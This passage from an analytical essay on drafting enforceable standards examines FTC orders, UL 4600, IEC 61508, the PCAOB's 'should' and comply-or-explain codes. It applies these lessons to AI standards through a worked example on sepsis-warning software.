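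The FTC's post *New and improved FTC data security orders* (January 2020) explained that its new orders still require a comprehensive programme but add specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. A law journal article, *New and improved*, quotes the FTC as having been "mindful" of the ruling. According to Mondaq's *New key features of FTC data security orders*, outside assessors must now also identify the evidence behind their conclusions, including their own sampling and interviews. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020) adds that the FTC can approve each assessor and reconsider that approval every two years.

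The ruling leaves some open standards enforceable. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel group for poor data security under the general ban on unfair practices. Courts can work out what a broad law means over many cases, but a company under an order needs to know in advance what would breach it. If an American regulator settled a case by ordering an AI company to maintain "a reasonable safety programme", it would risk repeating the FTC's mistake.

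### Naming who acts, when, and what they record

"Incidents shall be reported promptly" is a requirement, but it doesn't specify who must report, to whom or by when. Those involved can later claim that the job belonged to someone else or that three months was prompt. A better clause names an actor, a trigger, a deadline and a record: "The provider shall report the incident to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, and shall keep a copy of the report for five years."

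A law on reporting clinical trials shows the benefits and limits of this approach. American law requires the party responsible for most trials of drugs and medical devices to post the results on a public register, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 36% had not reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet imposed any.

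The precise wording did not produce compliance, but it let outsiders identify and count each breach using public data, which would have given a regulator a list of names to act on. Nobody could count breaches this way among the New York employers who posted no bias audit under Local Law 144.

The trigger is often the weakest part of such a clause. As with incident reports under the EU's code, a provider that monitors its systems badly gets more time. Drafters can reduce this problem by starting the clock when the provider "knew or should have known", but that allows some of the argument the deadline was meant to avoid. Very short deadlines can also lead to reports with little detail.

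### Minimum content for criteria that a company sets itself

A committee that lets companies set their own criteria can still specify what the criteria have to include.

UL 4600 relies heavily on this approach. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, published it in April 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced its extension to trucks. The standard requires a developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL says the standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the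 safety case."

Each clause has a list of "prompt elements", or topics for the developer to consider. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a newly paved black road. UL gives each element one of four grades:

- **Mandatory:** The safety case has to cover it.
- **Required:** The developer may leave it out only if it does not fit the vehicle.
- **Highly recommended:** The developer may leave it out, but has to record a reason.
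- **Recommended:** The developer may leave it out without giving a reason.

A developer also has to support some claims with specific measurements. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a clause on whether a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough, taken from the draft that UL's panel voted on. The developer has to report the false negative rate (how often the vehicle misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it detects objects that aren't there), and can add other measures.

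Requiring both figures stops a developer from reporting only the one that improved. Suppose a test vehicle keeps braking for pedestrians who don't exist. The developer could make its software less sensitive, which would reduce the false alarms but also make it miss more real pedestrians. With both figures in the safety case, an assessor can see the rise in missed pedestrians as well as the drop in false alarms.

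But requiring minimum content in a safety case doesn't set a minimum level of safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case is also responsible for defining what "safe" means in it. The checks on the safety case are also fairly weak. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess the technical substance. The assessor can be an employee of the company, and nobody has to publish the result. When the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

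This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether UL 4600 has made vehicles safer, because a researcher would need to know which companies conform before comparing their crash rates.

### Stating the test method

A limit does little to constrain a company that can choose how to measure its own performance. Specifying the measurement method fixes the data, the sample, the calculation and sometimes who runs the test. EU drafting rules call for reproducible tests partly for this reason.

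IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, links the rigour of the evidence to the danger. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. An informative annex on software describes three levels of rigour, which The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023) reproduces for assessors. At the lowest level, a test can rely on the tester's judgement, with few or no objective criteria for passing. The next requires objective criteria, such as how much of the software the tests covered. The highest requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests the lowest level for SIL 1 and 2, objective criteria where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4.

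A committee drafting an AI standard could copy this scale. It might accept a tester's judgement for software that recommends films but require a stated method and pass mark for software that controls a car's brakes.

Companies can also prepare for a test they know in advance. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on, so the cars passed even though the limit and the test method were both exact. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

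Testers can cheat as well. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution against fixed numerical limits. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

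The limits were the same for both groups, so the improvement came from the way auditors were chosen, paid and checked. This is some of the best evidence available on nominal compliance, because the plants were assigned at random. It suggests that an AI standards committee should consider who runs a bias test as carefully as how they calculate the ratio. Setting up a central fund to pay auditors would usually take a law rather than a standard.

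### Requiring a result as well as a process

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the standards for quality and environmental management, mainly require processes, so a factory can hold an ISO 14001 certificate and pollute more than an uncertified competitor. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI systems. Studies of whether the older certificates changed company behavior are therefore a useful guide to its likely effects.

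| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010), on ISO 9001 | Matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not | Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. |
| Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), on ISO 14001 | Compared about 3,700 American facilities, with statistical adjustments for the kinds that chose to join | Joining improved compliance with government environmental regulations. |
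| Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006), on ISO 9000, the family that includes ISO 9001 | Surveyed certified companies in China | Companies implemented the standard more thoroughly when customers cared about it, monitored them and could punish them. |
| Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011), on ISO 14001 | Compared certified American facilities by how well they had implemented the standard | Facilities that implemented it well had better environmental performance after certification than those that did so poorly. |

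The first two studies are evidence that certificates are more than paperwork. But the companies chose to seek certification, so even careful matching can't rule out that they were already better managed. The other two studies found large differences between companies with identical certificates. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether staff use the system every day or only prepare for the auditor's visit.

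Adding a required result gives outsiders something else to check. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the BUILD America 250 Act, an American bill on autonomous trucks, would require manufacturers to have a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one without automated driving. Unlike UL 4600, the bill would set the level of safety that the safety case must demonstrate.

Safety can be hard to prove when the harm is rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the chance of none over that distance is about 5%. A company could not drive that far before every software update, so its safety case has to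 include indirect evidence, such as simulations and minor crashes, and the company regains some choice over what to count.

Compliance with a result clause can also be judged only after the result occurs. Last year's results can show that a hiring tool rejected too many women, but a company's inadequate precautions against a catastrophe should be found before one happens. For such risks, a process requirement may be the only kind that works in time.

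### Requiring reasons for departures

A committee that can't agree on a "shall" can write a "should" and require anyone who departs from it to explain why. The strength of this approach depends on who reads the explanation and what they can do about it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has the strictest version. PCAOB's *Rule 3101*, in force since 2004, gives three groups of words fixed meanings:

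- "Must", "shall" and "is required" mark an unconditional duty.
- "Should" marks a "presumptively mandatory" duty. An auditor who does something else has to demonstrate that it achieved the standard's objectives, and has to document this as part of the audit.
- "May", "might" and "could" describe steps that the auditor has to think about but can decide not to take.

An auditor who ignores a "should" and can't justify doing so has violated the standard, just as if it had said "shall". "Should consider" is weaker, because the auditor normally has to consider the step but does not have to take it.

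The PCAOB applied these meanings to its existing standards as well as new ones. OSHA tried something similar with its crane rules, but the PCAOB adopted a rule on the subject, which the Securities and Exchange Commission approved after public comment. Goelzer (2004), who was a member of the board, argued in *Statement Regarding Imperatives in Board Standards* that sophisticated accountants already read the words this way, so the only real new duty was to document departures.

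The strict "should" has not made audits reliably good. PCAOB inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the share for all audits may be lower. These figures show that the inspectors had definite duties to check against, but not how auditors would have behaved under a weaker rule.

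IEC 61508 applies a similar idea to individual techniques. For each safety integrity level (SIL), a draft of its software part (IEC, 1997) graded each technique as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation for or against it. Formal proof, for example, was highly recommended at SIL 4, recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and had no recommendation either way at SIL 1. A developer who skipped a highly recommended technique had to explain why during safety planning and agree the reason with the assessor. Because the explanation is due before the work starts, the developer can't invent an excuse after running out of time.

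The draft used "should" even for this duty to explain, so an assessor might struggle to record a nonconformity for a missing explanation alone. But it also stated that developers "shall" select appropriate techniques for the safety level, and a developer that could give no reasons would find it hard to show that it had done so. According to Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, in another part of the standard the reason "shall be detailed". An assessor could therefore record a nonconformity under that part for a missing explanation alone.

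The 61508 Association tells assessors that a developer can use an alternative if it meets the spirit of the standard, but that the assessors have to check that it suits the safety level. The standard also grades the assessors' independence. At SIL 3, an assessment by someone who merely had no part in the work is "positively not recommended", and the standard advises the developer to use a separate department or organisation.

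Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, expects reasons for departing from a whole standard. Under the *Discipline guidance* its staff use to assess safety reports on hazardous sites, an operator whose safety systems don't follow a recognised standard such as IEC 61508 should justify this in its report.

The longest record of "comply or explain" comes from the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers the boards of listed companies. Its provisions mostly use "should", such as the provision that a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. The listing rules require companies to state whether they followed each provision and to give reasons if they did not. Mainly shareholders, and no regulator, judge whether those reasons are good enough, and shareholders who are not satisfied can vote against directors or sell their shares.

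Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 large British companies outside the financial sector from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the Code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations. A typical one would be that the board "believes the current arrangements are in the best interests of shareholders", which could be used to justify any departure. A wider study for the European Commission in 2009 found that more than 60% of explanations by listed companies in 18 EU countries were not informative enough.

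Arcot and Bruno also found that companies that departed from the Code for genuine reasons of their own performed better than companies that followed it mechanically. This is a good reason not to treat every departure as a failure. It doesn't prove that departures improved performance, since successful companies may have more freedom to ignore a code.

Shareholders sometimes object. In 2008 Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, executive chairman, contrary to the Code, and explained its reasons at length. At the next year's annual meeting, a motion to appoint an independent chairman sooner than planned received more than a third of the votes. The motion failed, but the company had to defend its explanation in public.

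| System | Does a departure need a reason? | Who can reject the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC "should" | No | Nobody |
| IETF SHOULD | Yes, but not in writing | Nobody in particular |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Yes, published | Shareholders, by voting or selling |
| UL 4600, highly recommended | Yes, in the safety case | An assessor, who can be an employee |
| IEC 61508, highly recommended | Yes, during safety planning | An assessor, whose independence has to increase with the danger |
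| PCAOB "should" | Yes, in the audit file | PCAOB inspectors, who can lead to sanctions |

If an AI standard only required companies to explain departures from it, many of the explanations would probably be formulaic. To get better explanations, the standard could require a company to state the specific circumstances behind the departure, what it did instead and why that protects people equally well. It could also give someone outside the company the power to reject the explanation.

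### The case against strictness

Fixed tests and lists of techniques go out of date. *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture, warned that many of the software techniques described in the standard were obsolete, and that newer versions had replaced or substantially changed all the formal methods on one list. The 1997 draft marked the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That was sensible advice about the AI of the 1990s, but an assessor who applied it mechanically today would be judging a very different technology.

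The duty to give reasons makes this less harmful, since a developer can explain why an old entry no longer fits. Frequent revision also helps. UL planned to update UL 4600 every year or two, and it lets companies claim conformity with an older edition during a reasonable transition. But AI changes so quickly that a test could be useless within months, and a committee that needs a year to agree on a revision can't keep up. The committee could put the purpose and minimum content in the standard and leave the current test to a body that can revise it faster, though companies would then have less say over what binds them.

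Strict clauses can also make people stop thinking. When the PCAOB proposed Rule 3101, one commenter feared that standard-setters would overuse words such as "must", which could provoke "unthinking performance" by auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replied that the PCAOB expected to use unconditional duties sparingly. The concern also applies to AI audits, because a team that spends its time on a compulsory list of tests has less time to look for problems that aren't on the list.

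Finally, drafters dilute clauses that they know will bind people. British ministers dropped the "shall" on timely updates when they turned the code for connected devices into law, and the promise not to punish whistleblowers became an example in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. A clause with a strict verb may therefore require less, which makes a well-enforced "should" a better choice than a "shall" that requires almost nothing. It is hard to know how often drafters dilute clauses this way, because committees rarely publish the ones they abandoned.

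### One weak clause in three steps

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for software that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its first draft is:

> The provider should monitor the system's performance after release and take appropriate action where necessary.

A provider can ignore this and still conform. The committee begins by making it a requirement with an actor, a trigger, a deadline and a record:

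> The provider shall measure the system's performance at each hospital every three months. If performance has declined, the provider's safety manager shall decide within 14 days whether to correct, restrict or withdraw the system, and shall record the decision and the reasons.

An auditor can now record a nonconformity if a measurement or decision is missing, and a court can find out who decided to leave a failing system in use. The cost is modest, mainly staff time. But the provider still chooses what "performance" means, and could choose accuracy. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays, of which roughly 7% involved sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Software that never gave a warning would have missed all of them and still been correct for about 93% of the stays.

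The committee therefore adds minimum content and a test method:

> The provider shall measure at least the share of sepsis cases that the system missed and the share of its warnings that were false. Doctors who have not seen the warnings shall identify the cases in a random sample of patient records that includes at least 200 cases. The provider shall set a limit for each share before release and shall treat any result above its limit as a decline.

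The provider can no longer use an accuracy figure to hide missed patients, and hospitals can compare products. But this version takes doctors much more time. If 7% of patients have sepsis, doctors have to read nearly 3,000 records to find 200 cases, which takes almost 500 hours at ten minutes each. The committee could cut the sample to 40 cases, which would take about 100 hours. But if the software missed 8 of the 40, the true share of missed cases could plausibly be from 10% to 35%, a range too wide to detect a moderate decline. With 200 cases and the same 20% missed, the range would be about 15% to 26%. A small hospital may not see 200 cases in three months, so it would have to measure less often or accept a less certain result.

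The provider could also still set a lax limit, such as missing half of all cases. The committee's last change adds a required result and a duty to give reasons:

> The provider shall not leave the system in use at a hospital where patients with sepsis wait longer for treatment than they did before the hospital adopted it. The provider shall not use a different measure or test method unless it has first explained to the hospital in writing why that measure or method protects patients at least as well, and the hospital has agreed.

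This catches software that performs well in tests but gives so many warnings that nurses ignore them. It also lets the provider replace the test when a better one appears, if the provider can persuade a customer who has good reason to care about the answer.

Providers would probably resist this version most. They don't control staffing, so a shortage of nurses could lengthen waiting times and force a hospital to stop using software that was helping. A hospital that never recorded its earlier waiting times would have nothing to compare with. If providers refused a "shall" for the required result, the committee could change it to a "should" and require the provider to give the hospital its reasons before leaving the system in use. The hospital could then switch the software off if it found those reasons weak.
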